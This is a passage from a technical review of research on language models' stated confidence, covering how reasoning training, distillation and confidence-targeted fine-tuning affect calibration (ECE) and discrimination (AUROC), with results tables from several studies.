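| 14B, AIME (mathematics contest) | 11% → 47% → 58% | 0.760 → 0.342 → 0.222 | 0.670 → 0.847 → 0.873 |
| 14B, SuperGPQA (graduate exams) | 29% → 41% → 41% | 0.514 → 0.386 → 0.378 | 0.597 → 0.633 → 0.627 |
| 14B, SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 6% → 6% → 5% | 0.625 → 0.719 → 0.705 | 0.622 → 0.613 → 0.632 |
| 32B, AIME | 10% → 66% → 51% | 0.752 → 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.695 → 0.813 → 0.928 |
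| 32B, SuperGPQA | 31% → 48% → 50% | 0.446 → 0.352 → 0.298 | 0.644 → 0.659 → 0.665 |
| 32B, SimpleQA | 5% → 7% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.615 → 0.611 → 0.615 |

Discrimination improved a great deal on contest mathematics (AIME), slightly on exams and not at all on obscure facts. The AIME figures are imprecise because they come from only 60 problems, each answered five times. But discrimination improved similarly on logic puzzles, where AUROC rose from 0.489 to 0.797 at 14 billion parameters and from 0.556 to 0.876 at 32 billion. Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics also improved calibration on other subjects.

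### Fewer admissions of ignorance

The reasoning models in that study rarely declined to answer. Across two sets of factual questions, the ordinary 32B model left 2,492 unanswered, the distilled model 76 and the one trained with reinforcement learning 63. For the 14B models, the figures were 1,136, 102 and 103. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right 2% to 4% of the time, and their ECE was between 0.65 and 0.72.

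Zeng and colleagues suggest that small reasoning models are worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. The cause may be a lack of general alignment training rather than reasoning itself. The distilled models were trained from base models and skipped this step, which may have taught the ordinary models to decline to answer. AUROC hardly fell on the questions that the models did attempt, so their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well.

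Declining to answer also makes the ordinary models look better calibrated, because the expected calibration error (ECE) leaves out the questions they declined. On questions that all three 14B models attempted, ECE still rose from 0.598 for the ordinary model to 0.692 after distillation. For the 32B models, it rose from 0.591 to 0.640 after distillation, then fell to 0.600 with reinforcement learning.

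These results seem to contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who found better calibration on factual questions with the same distilled 32B model. Some of the difference is explained by how the models were asked for their confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of a category, the distilled model was no longer better calibrated than the ordinary model on NonambigQA, with an ECE of 0.380 against 0.374. Its AUROC was still higher, at 0.770 against 0.672. SimpleQA is also much harder, and a model that is right 7% of the time must state very low confidence to be well calibrated.

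### Alternatives in the reasoning text

A model that reasons at length can base its stated confidence on that reasoning. Suppose it considers Cambridge as Babbage's birthplace, then London, then returns to Cambridge. The confidence it then states can reflect how often it switched answers and how plausible the alternatives seemed, much as self-consistency reflects disagreement between separate replies.

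In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma varied how long R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned on 270 questions. They cut the reasoning off at a fixed length or extended it by adding "Wait," whenever the model was about to stop. With no reasoning, AUROC was 0.56. On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning made the model better at judging its own answers, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

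Podolak and Verma also measured disagreement among ten short answers, which together used about as many tokens as the reasoning. This method had an AUROC of 0.89 on factual questions and 0.86 on mathematics. Stated confidence after 200 tokens of reasoning reached only 0.73 on mathematics. Reasoning removed most of the gap between the two methods on factual questions but left a large one on mathematics.

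Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answer. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about that prediction separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's own confidence did (0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has no hidden confidence to report and has to bring out its uncertainty by writing out its reasoning.

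That conclusion is too strong. The study's prompt told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so the text could contain remarks such as "I'm pretty confident" that GPT-4o-mini could use. An internal signal could also have shaped which alternatives the model wrote down. Kumaran and colleagues found such a signal in Gemma 3 27B right after it answered, even though it had not reasoned at length first.

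Yoon and colleagues tried to identify which parts of the reasoning matter. They had GPT-4.1 remove parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning text, then asked the 32B model for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning text left in the prompt | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC on TriviaQA | ECE on NonambigQA | AUROC on NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
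| No "I think", "maybe" and the like | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without the alternatives, almost all the improvement in calibration disappeared, but about half the improvement in AUROC remained on TriviaQA and most of it remained on NonambigQA. The alternatives seem to lower confidence overall more than they help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

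Removing the hedging words made the model more overconfident but raised AUROC. These words may lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. Or GPT-4.1 may have been able to answer many of the questions itself and, as a side effect, made the correct reasoning sound firmer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which examined 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models, gives some reason to distrust hedges. It found that reasoning training makes models express uncertainty more often, but that these expressions often don't predict whether the answer is right. In other cases they were associated with wrong answers, which would make them useful warnings.

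Ordinary models can also benefit from considering alternatives. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of long reasoning in the prompts of three ordinary 32B models. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796, and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. EXAONE-3.5 became slightly less accurate, but its AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.798. Some of the gains are overstated because the comparison prompt asked for confidence in a second message, which lowered AUROC. Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.696 with the examples, lower than the 0.720 it reached with a single-message prompt.

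A confidence number that summarises alternative answers is a real signal because it depends on which answers the model rates as plausible. The question and final answer alone don't provide that information. Song and colleagues would still not call it introspection if another model could judge equally well from the same text.

The signal fails when the same mistake keeps coming back. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 8B and 32B eight times per problem, with thinking on and off. If n of the replies are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong replies agree is

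C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

C is the share of pairs of wrong replies that give the same answer. With six wrong replies, four of them "12", one "15" and one "20", C is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. Turning thinking on raised the average C in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Althoubi compared separate replies, not alternatives within one reply, but when a model repeatedly reaches the same wrong answer, fewer competing answers probably come up in its reasoning. Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the replies were right, from 37% to 14%.

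### Length as a cue

Models tend to reason for longer before wrong answers than before right ones. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning text for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for right ones, depending on the benchmark, though the lengths overlapped a great deal. A model could therefore give fairly good confidence estimates by stating lower confidence after longer reasoning. Zeng and colleagues found that stated confidence falls as reasoning gets longer, and Cacioli found the same in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

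Althoubi reports that Devic and colleagues (2026) used length alone to predict correctness and got AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. They attributed the difference to reasoning training. Althoubi reproduced their results on multiple-choice questions but attributes the difference to the format of the answer instead. On open-ended mathematics, he found that length was as informative with thinking off as with it on, and the strongest result in his study came from a model with no reasoning training.

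The length of a model's reasoning is hard to classify as a signal or a surface pattern. It reflects how hard the problem was for this model, which the question alone may not show. But anyone who sees the text can count its words, and the count doesn't show whether any step is wrong. An experiment could separate the two by adding text that contains no new information. If the stated confidence fell, the model would be responding to length itself. *U-Space* reports a similar test on uncertainty scores that a program calculates from the model's computation, rather than on stated confidence, and the padding alone changed those scores.

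### Reasoning into certainty

A long argument can also make an answer look better than it is. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and the others' sizes are unpublished, so none is known to have fewer than 70 billion.

Claude and o3-mini were tested with different amounts of reasoning. On GPQA's hard science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their stated confidence must also have risen by about five points. The clearest evidence of this rise comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

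This mechanism would be a surface pattern if confidence rose by the same amount for right and wrong answers. It would be worse than uninformative if confidence rose more for wrong answers. Althoubi reports that Fu and colleagues (2026) found the latter. Mei and colleagues don't give AUROCs, so readers can't tell from their results which of these happened in their models.

Calculated measures of confidence show how this could happen in other models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that Qwen2.5's uncertainty on school mathematics fell during both correct and incorrect reasoning, although the shape of the decline helped predict whether the reasoning was correct. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, the result depended on the training method. A Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning ended up more confident in its correct reasoning. One trained with on-policy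 distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's text, became more confident in its incorrect reasoning toward the end.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, told it to find flaws and asked how confident it was in the original answer. Calibration improved for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but got worse for Claude. Being told to find flaws might lower a model's confidence in every answer, so the improvement could come from that general drop rather than from better judgement.

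### The habit that reasoning leaves in place

Reasoning training also starts from a model that already states high confidence. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of confidences before reward training the "confidence prior". Qwen3 8B's average accuracy was 59% on their mathematics sets and 45% on the others. Adding its ECE to these accuracies gives an average stated confidence of roughly 94% and 92%, so stated confidence was only about 2 points lower where accuracy was 14 points lower.

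They trace the habit's persistence to how rarely the model tries low numbers. If πᵢ is the probability of writing number i, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward over all the numbers, the push toward that number is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence with probability 0.98 and 30% confidence with probability 0.02. If the reward is minus the squared error, the expected gradient toward stating 30% is about 0.008. If the model stated each number half the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 13 times as large.

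The habit of using little of the confidence scale slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues' training curves for Qwen3 8B show no rise in AUROC, but their final tests show that training with a reward for accurate confidence raised it from 0.719 to 0.824 on the mathematics sets and from 0.657 to 0.694 on the other sets. When they fine-tuned the model to use more of the scale before training it with the same reward, AUROC reached 0.863 and 0.713, respectively.

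### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Models can state somewhat informative confidence without long reasoning. The models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in Kim and Kang had an average AUROC of 0.70 when they wrote only a short guess and a probability, and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.71 without long reasoning. Some of that discrimination probably reflects the difficulty of the questions.

Better reasoning isn't sufficient for better confidence either. The distilled 14B and 32B models were overconfident by about 70 points on obscure facts, and Qwen3 8B still gives high confidence to answers that are wrong more often than not.

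Reasoning helps calibration, and the evidence is strongest for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on contest mathematics and logic puzzles. On factual questions, it has improved calibration in some tests and worsened it in others. These comparisons use models from late 2024 and early 2025. The closest 2026 test is Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. It measured calculated signals instead of stated confidence, so it doesn't replicate the earlier comparisons.

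There is little evidence for models below 14 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models shrinks as models get smaller, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave mostly saturated confidence scores. At 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b did well when it stated its confidence before answering, but that study included no non-reasoning version of the model for comparison.

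If the sceptic's second premise means that models can't reason well enough to judge any of their answers, it is therefore wrong for models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. It could still be right for models of a few billion parameters, though Wang and colleagues' results with Qwen3 8B suggest that practice in solving problems would not be enough to fix this inability.

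## Teaching small models to state better confidence

Rewarding Qwen3 8B for right answers barely improved its stated confidence, but training the confidence directly did improve it. Researchers have trained models as small as 1.5 billion parameters this way, and their stated confidence usually improves a great deal. The models may be learning to state an assessment of their answers that they could already make, or they may be learning a new pattern, such as stating low confidence on questions about obscure people.

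### A scoring rule for written numbers

A single answer can't show whether the confidence stated for it was right. If a model states 70% and its answer is correct, 70% may still have been the best number. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest on average when the model states the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule.

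Suppose an answer has probability η of being right and the model states p. With squared error, the average penalty is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals η. Absolute error, which looks just as reasonable, doesn't have this property. The table shows both penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

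| Stated confidence | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the model does best by claiming to be certain.

A language model gives a probability to every number it could write, so ConfTuner averages the squared error over all of them:

ℓ = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Here qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If η is 0.7, a model that is equally likely to write 60 and 80 has an average penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for always writing 70. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the number closest to η.

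This rule rewards a model for stating confidence that accurately reflects the information it has, but that information may be only how hard the question looks. A model that can't distinguish between the questions in a group scores best by stating its average accuracy on that group. The proof defines η by the question alone, so a model would meet the definition perfectly if it stated how often it gets that question right, whatever answer it gave.

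ConfTuner also shares a weakness with the reward training that Wang and colleagues analysed. Both are slow to change the probability of a number that the model almost never writes, although ConfTuner can do so without the model first writing that number.

### What ConfTuner's training changed

Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training needed 2,000 questions with one answer each and took about four minutes on four GPUs.

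Average ECE across HotpotQA and four other question sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen, and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. For all three models, average AUROC rose from 0.52–0.62 to 0.67–0.69. Post-hoc recalibration could also have lowered ECE, but it could not have improved the ranking of answers this much.

After training, Llama's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the untrained model's P(True), with an average AUROC of 0.674 against 0.669. Training may have taught the model to express as a number a judgment it could already make when asked "true or false?". But the similar averages could also be a coincidence, because the two signals did well on different kinds of questions. P(True) was much better on trivia (0.775 against 0.682) and worse on common misconceptions (0.519 against 0.574).

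Two of the other experiments suggest that much of the gain didn't come from examining the answer. The trained Llama had an average AUROC of 0.643 when asked for its confidence before answering, compared with 0.592 for the untrained model when asked afterward. About 60% of the improvement was therefore present before the model had written anything it could check. Asking early lowered AUROC most on school mathematics, from 0.701 to 0.624, presumably because the working contains useful evidence there.

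The researchers also trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. Llama can't have had privileged access to GPT-4o's uncertainty, so the same training can produce useful ratings without any self-knowledge.

### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B

Many other methods start by asking the model each question several times and using the share of right answers as the target confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B, after publishing the plan and the rules for judging the result. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target was 5% if none of the ten answers was right, 15% if one was, and so on up to 95% for ten.

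The plan also included a filter that kept a question only if the model's most common answer was correct. This was meant to avoid teaching the model wrong answers, but it removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Gemma had answered 963 of the questions correctly all ten times, 729 wrongly all ten times, and only 308 sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly. After filtering, 1,107 questions remained, and at least 87% of them had a target confidence of 95%.

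A model trained on these examples could do well by always stating 95% confidence, and Gemma came close to doing so. On 1,000 new trivia questions, its share of near-maximum confidences rose from 97.7% to 98.4%, while AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The published rules required stopping after these results.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. This time, AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model used only two numbers, writing 5% beside 494 answers and 95% beside 498. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it marked 95% and 22.3% of those it marked 5%.

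With two values, AUROC has a simple form. If H is the share of right answers that get the high number and F is the share of wrong answers that get it,

AUROC = (1 + H − F) / 2.

Here H is about 0.78 and F is about 0.23, which gives 0.774. The same counts imply an ECE of about 0.18, because the model is overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 5%. A user could recalibrate the two numbers to 77% and 22%, but the answers would still fall into only two confidence groups.

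Accuracy was 49.7% after the second attempt, 7.5 points lower than before training. Something about the fine-tuning other than training on wrong answers probably caused the loss, because accuracy fell by almost the same amount in the first attempt, when the filter had removed questions whose most common answer was wrong.

### Where the low numbers came from

Setting the targets requires an answer key, because the model's samples show only which answers it gives, not which are correct. Cacioli nevertheless describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples and not from an outside source of correct answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, this method sets the target at 5%, whereas true self-consistency would give the question a high score.

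The distinction also explains why the ten-sample score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The paper presents the trained model as recovering about three-quarters of that signal in a single reply. But calculating the score requires checking ten attempts at the same question against the answer key, so a user with a new question could not do it.

To check whether the targets mattered, Cacioli trained another copy of Gemma on the same questions and answers, but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions. This copy learned its training examples about as well as the first one, yet its AUROC on new questions was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on matching the low numbers with the questions the model got wrong, and wasn't caused by fine-tuning alone, practice with the format or seeing low numbers.

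The control doesn't show what the model learned from that match. Each training question came with one answer and one target, so the model could have linked the target to the question, the answer or its own state when it produced the answer. Questions about obscure people, for example, probably had low targets more often than questions about famous ones. Shuffling breaks all of these links, so it can't isolate the one the model used. Cacioli lists this possibility among the study's limits.

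Probes give some support to the idea that training brought out information the model already had. Cacioli fitted probes to Gemma's activations from before training, at two positions and three layers. The main probe had an AUROC of 0.805 and the best one 0.837, compared with 0.774 for the model's stated confidence after training. Those activations therefore already contained the information needed for the improvement. But the probes learned from marked answers to the same 2,000 questions, so they could have picked up the same clues about difficulty that the fine-tuned model did.

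Cacioli also grouped questions by their success rate in the ten samples. AUROC didn't reliably improve within any group, and it fell in the middle one. Even confidence that exactly matched the model's success rate on each question would barely separate right from wrong answers within these groups, so this result doesn't show that stated confidence follows only difficulty.

### Self-checking that nobody rewarded

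Training on confidence can also change how a model reasons. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on school mathematics problems. The target confidence was again the share of ten sampled answers that were right. The model freely wrote its working and answer, then its confidence, and the training penalised only errors in the confidence.

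On new problems of the same kind, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813 and its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. For the smaller Qwen model, AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.677 and ECE fell from 0.193 to 0.055. After training, about 20% of Llama's replies contained self-checking, such as recalculating a result, up from under 1.5%. Replies with low confidence were longer and contained more self-checking.

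The training did not reward self-checking, but it could still arise, because the parameters that produce the stated confidence also help produce the working, and nothing in the training kept the working from changing. It is hard to establish that confidence "triggers" self-verification, as the paper's title puts it, because the model produces its working before it states its confidence, and a difficult problem could lead to both self-checking and low confidence.

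A control with random confidence targets separates some of these effects. With random targets, Llama's ECE was about 0.107, which is about 0.05 higher than with correct targets but only about half of the untrained model's 0.207. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement in calibration came from learning to write lower numbers, which required no information about which problems the model could solve. The increase in length mostly disappeared with random targets. Replies averaged about 227 tokens before training, 289 with correct targets and 239 with random ones.

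Llama was similarly calibrated when Jang and colleagues asked for its confidence before the working rather than after. They take this as a sign that the confidence reflects internal uncertainty. The result shows that Llama could be calibrated without using the length of its working or the self-checks in it. But its confidence could still have been based on how hard the problem looked, as with model C.

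### A small model that asks a larger one

With all these targets, if a model answers a question correctly in six attempts out of ten, its right and wrong answers all get the same target of 60%, so it gets no practice in telling them apart. ConfTuner avoids this by scoring each answer separately.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of target in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*. Their system, COREA, gives each question to a small model first and passes it to a 32-billion-parameter model if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. They trained the small model by reinforcement learning on 16,000 mathematics problems, with one reward for right answers and another for confidence close to the target.

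Targets for individual answers gave a higher AUROC than question-level targets with two of the three distance measures Zhang and colleagues tried, and a lower AUROC with the third. Individual targets gave the highest AUROC, 0.74, but the team chose a question-level version with an AUROC of 0.72 because it balanced accuracy and calibration better. The table shows averages over six question sets for their main model, Qwen2.5 7B.

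| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 52.8% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Stated, after a reward for right answers only | 66.9% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the activations of that model | 66.9% | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Separate model that sees only the question | 66.9% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Stated, after a reward for right answers and confidence | 67.8% | 0.12 | 0.72 |

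The fourth row is close to the outsider test. The separate model started from the same Qwen2.5 7B, learned how often the small model answered each training question correctly, and then predicted the small model's success on new questions. Its predictions were much worse than the trained model's stated confidence, so difficulty judged from the question alone doesn't explain the result well. But the trained model also had the advantage of stating its confidence after working through the question. An outsider that could read that working might have done as well.

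Zhang and colleagues report that the reward for confidence does not hurt correctness, but this holds for only two of the four models they trained, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. Compared with a reward for right answers only, accuracy was 4.5 points lower for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 1.9 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models were still much better calibrated, with ECE falling from 0.60 to 0.07 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 0.47 to 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B.

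COREA passes a question from the small model to a large one when the small model's stated confidence falls below a threshold, set here at the large model's accuracy. On science and common-sense questions, it passed on 59% of the questions and got 69.7% right, compared with 71.4% for the large model alone, at an estimated cost 16.8% lower. On mathematics datasets not used in training, it passed on 35.5% and cut the estimated cost by 21.5%, also with a 1.7-point loss in accuracy. When the small model had been trained only to answer correctly, its stated confidence was so high that just 1% of the science and common-sense questions were passed on, and the system's accuracy was 62.7%. The cost estimates assume that price rises in proportion to parameter count.

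### Targets that take account of wrong answers

A share of right answers treats all failures alike. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times seems surer than one that gives ten different wrong answers, but both have a score of zero. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, built a method called CogAlign that gives the two cases different targets. If no sample is right, the target is

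0.25 × (1 − a) × (1 − E / ln 10),

where a is the share of replies in which the model declines to answer, and E is the entropy of its wrong answers, a measure of how varied they are. Ten identical wrong answers give a target of 25%, and ten different ones give 0%. If some samples are right, the target is the share of right ones plus a bonus for variety among the rest, since scattered errors mean that the right answer has no strong rival.

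This target reflects how firmly the model holds an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Every adjustment raises the target above accuracy, so a model that matched the targets exactly would be somewhat overconfident. Even so, training on these targets gave better calibration than training on plain accuracy. On the two kinds of questions used in training, ECE for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.265 before training to 0.075, compared with 0.102 when the target was plain accuracy. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 0.273 to 0.078, compared with 0.148.

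The models evidently didn't follow the targets very closely. Li, He and colleagues collected questions on which a model's sampled answers were always wrong and highly varied, so the target confidence was below 5%. Average confidence on these questions fell from 93% to 54%, which was still far above the target. On questions the model always got right, it fell only from 99% to 91%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 6 to 37 percentage points.

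### Training without an answer key

All these methods require known correct answers, so it is unclear whether a model has learned to report its own judgement or has learned from the answer key where it tends to fail. A method that never uses an answer key avoids this ambiguity.

Hedna (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, describes such a method, called SECL. It uses the gap between a model's stated confidence and its P(True), which is usually better calibrated. The model teaches itself to state something closer to its P(True) while it is in use:

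1. A program monitors the incoming questions for a change in the model's uncertainty, which suggests a new subject.
2. When it detects one, the original model answers 50 questions, states its confidence and makes up some wrong alternatives to each answer.
3. The program calculates P(True) for the answer and adjusts it using the alternatives, so that a model inclined to call everything true doesn't get a high target.
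4. If the stated confidence differs from this target by more than one bin, a small LoRA update moves it closer.

Hedna tested four small models, including Llama 3.2 3B, from three families on school mathematics, exams, science and common misconceptions. ECE fell by 56% to 78% after the models trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions. A paper with the same title (2026) reports that accuracy held steady. The trained confidence was better calibrated than the P(True) signal used to train it.

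The method used no answer key, so if the stated numbers contain any new information about particular answers, it must have come from the model. A fall in ECE doesn't show that they do, since lowering all of an overconfident model's numbers would also reduce ECE. Hedna lists a trade-off between calibration and discrimination among the method's limitations. P(True) can also depend on how plausible an answer looks, in which case the model would be learning to state that plausibility.

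### New subjects and new formats

A model that had only memorised which topics deserve low confidence should do badly on topics it never trained on. Several of these studies tested this. The table shows average AUROC on question sets absent from training, and the change in accuracy on the same sets.

| Study | Model | AUROC on new question sets | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 → 0.66 | −2.1 |
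| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 → 0.68 | −0.7 |
| | Ministral 8B | 0.52 → 0.65 | −0.4 |
| Jang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 → 0.68 | +9.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.57 → 0.61 | +3.1 |
| CogAlign | Llama 3 8B | 0.56 → 0.65 | +1.6 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.57 → 0.69 | about 0 |
| Cacioli | Gemma 3 4B | 0.54 → 0.62 | +23.2 |

All eight models improved, so memorised topics can't be the whole explanation. But the gains were uneven. Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC on harder mathematics rose only from 0.599 to 0.603, and Ministral 8B stayed near chance on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. The training subject also matters. Llama's average AUROC was 0.674 when Li, Wu and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA and 0.641 when they trained it on school mathematics.

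Learned cues about question difficulty could also transfer. Unfamiliar names and long calculations make questions harder in many subjects, so a model that had learned to state lower confidence when they appear would give better confidence estimates on new question sets without assessing its answers.

ConfTuner provides the best test of whether training carries over to new formats. After training only on percentages, the three models had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low". Their average AUROC was 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for the untrained models. Training also raised Llama's AUROC from 0.624 to 0.682 when it expressed its doubts in ordinary sentences, which GPT-4o converted into numbers. A pattern tied to particular digits wouldn't have this effect, so the training must have changed something that both digits and words depend on, though that could still be an estimate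 of difficulty.

The accuracy column matters because a model can get better at spotting its errors by making more obvious ones. CogAlign preserved accuracy best, also staying within half a point of the untrained models on its training subjects. ConfTuner's accuracy losses were small on average but reached 3 to 6 points on StrategyQA. Gemma 3 4B gained 23 points on exam questions, but it also wrote its answers differently after training, and Cacioli needed a different program to read them. The gain remains unexplained and shouldn't be taken as proof that confidence training improves knowledge. Comparing it with the results of the model trained on shuffled targets doesn't help, because only 66 of that model's 498 replies were readable.

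### The missing test

Replacing a model's answer with a different one would show whether the confidence it was trained to state depends on the answer at all. Comparing its stated confidence in right answers and plausible wrong ones would show whether that confidence depends on correctness. ConfTuner, CogAlign, the study by Jang and colleagues and the Gemma experiment don't include either test.

The method that comes closest is ADVICE, which Seo and colleagues designed to make confidence depend on the answer in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trained models' confidence fell sharply when the answer was hidden, which shows that training changed how they used the text. Better transfer scores alone couldn't have shown this. But a model could pass this test by checking only that an answer is present and looks suitable.

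A harder test would be to repeat Kim and Kang's comparison of right answers with plausible wrong answers to the same question, before and after confidence training, on subjects absent from the training. Their comparison gave a within-question AUROC of about 0.55. If the overall AUROC rose after training but the within-question figure stayed near 0.55, the model would have learned mainly which questions are hard. If both rose and accuracy didn't fall, the model would have become better at assessing the answers themselves.
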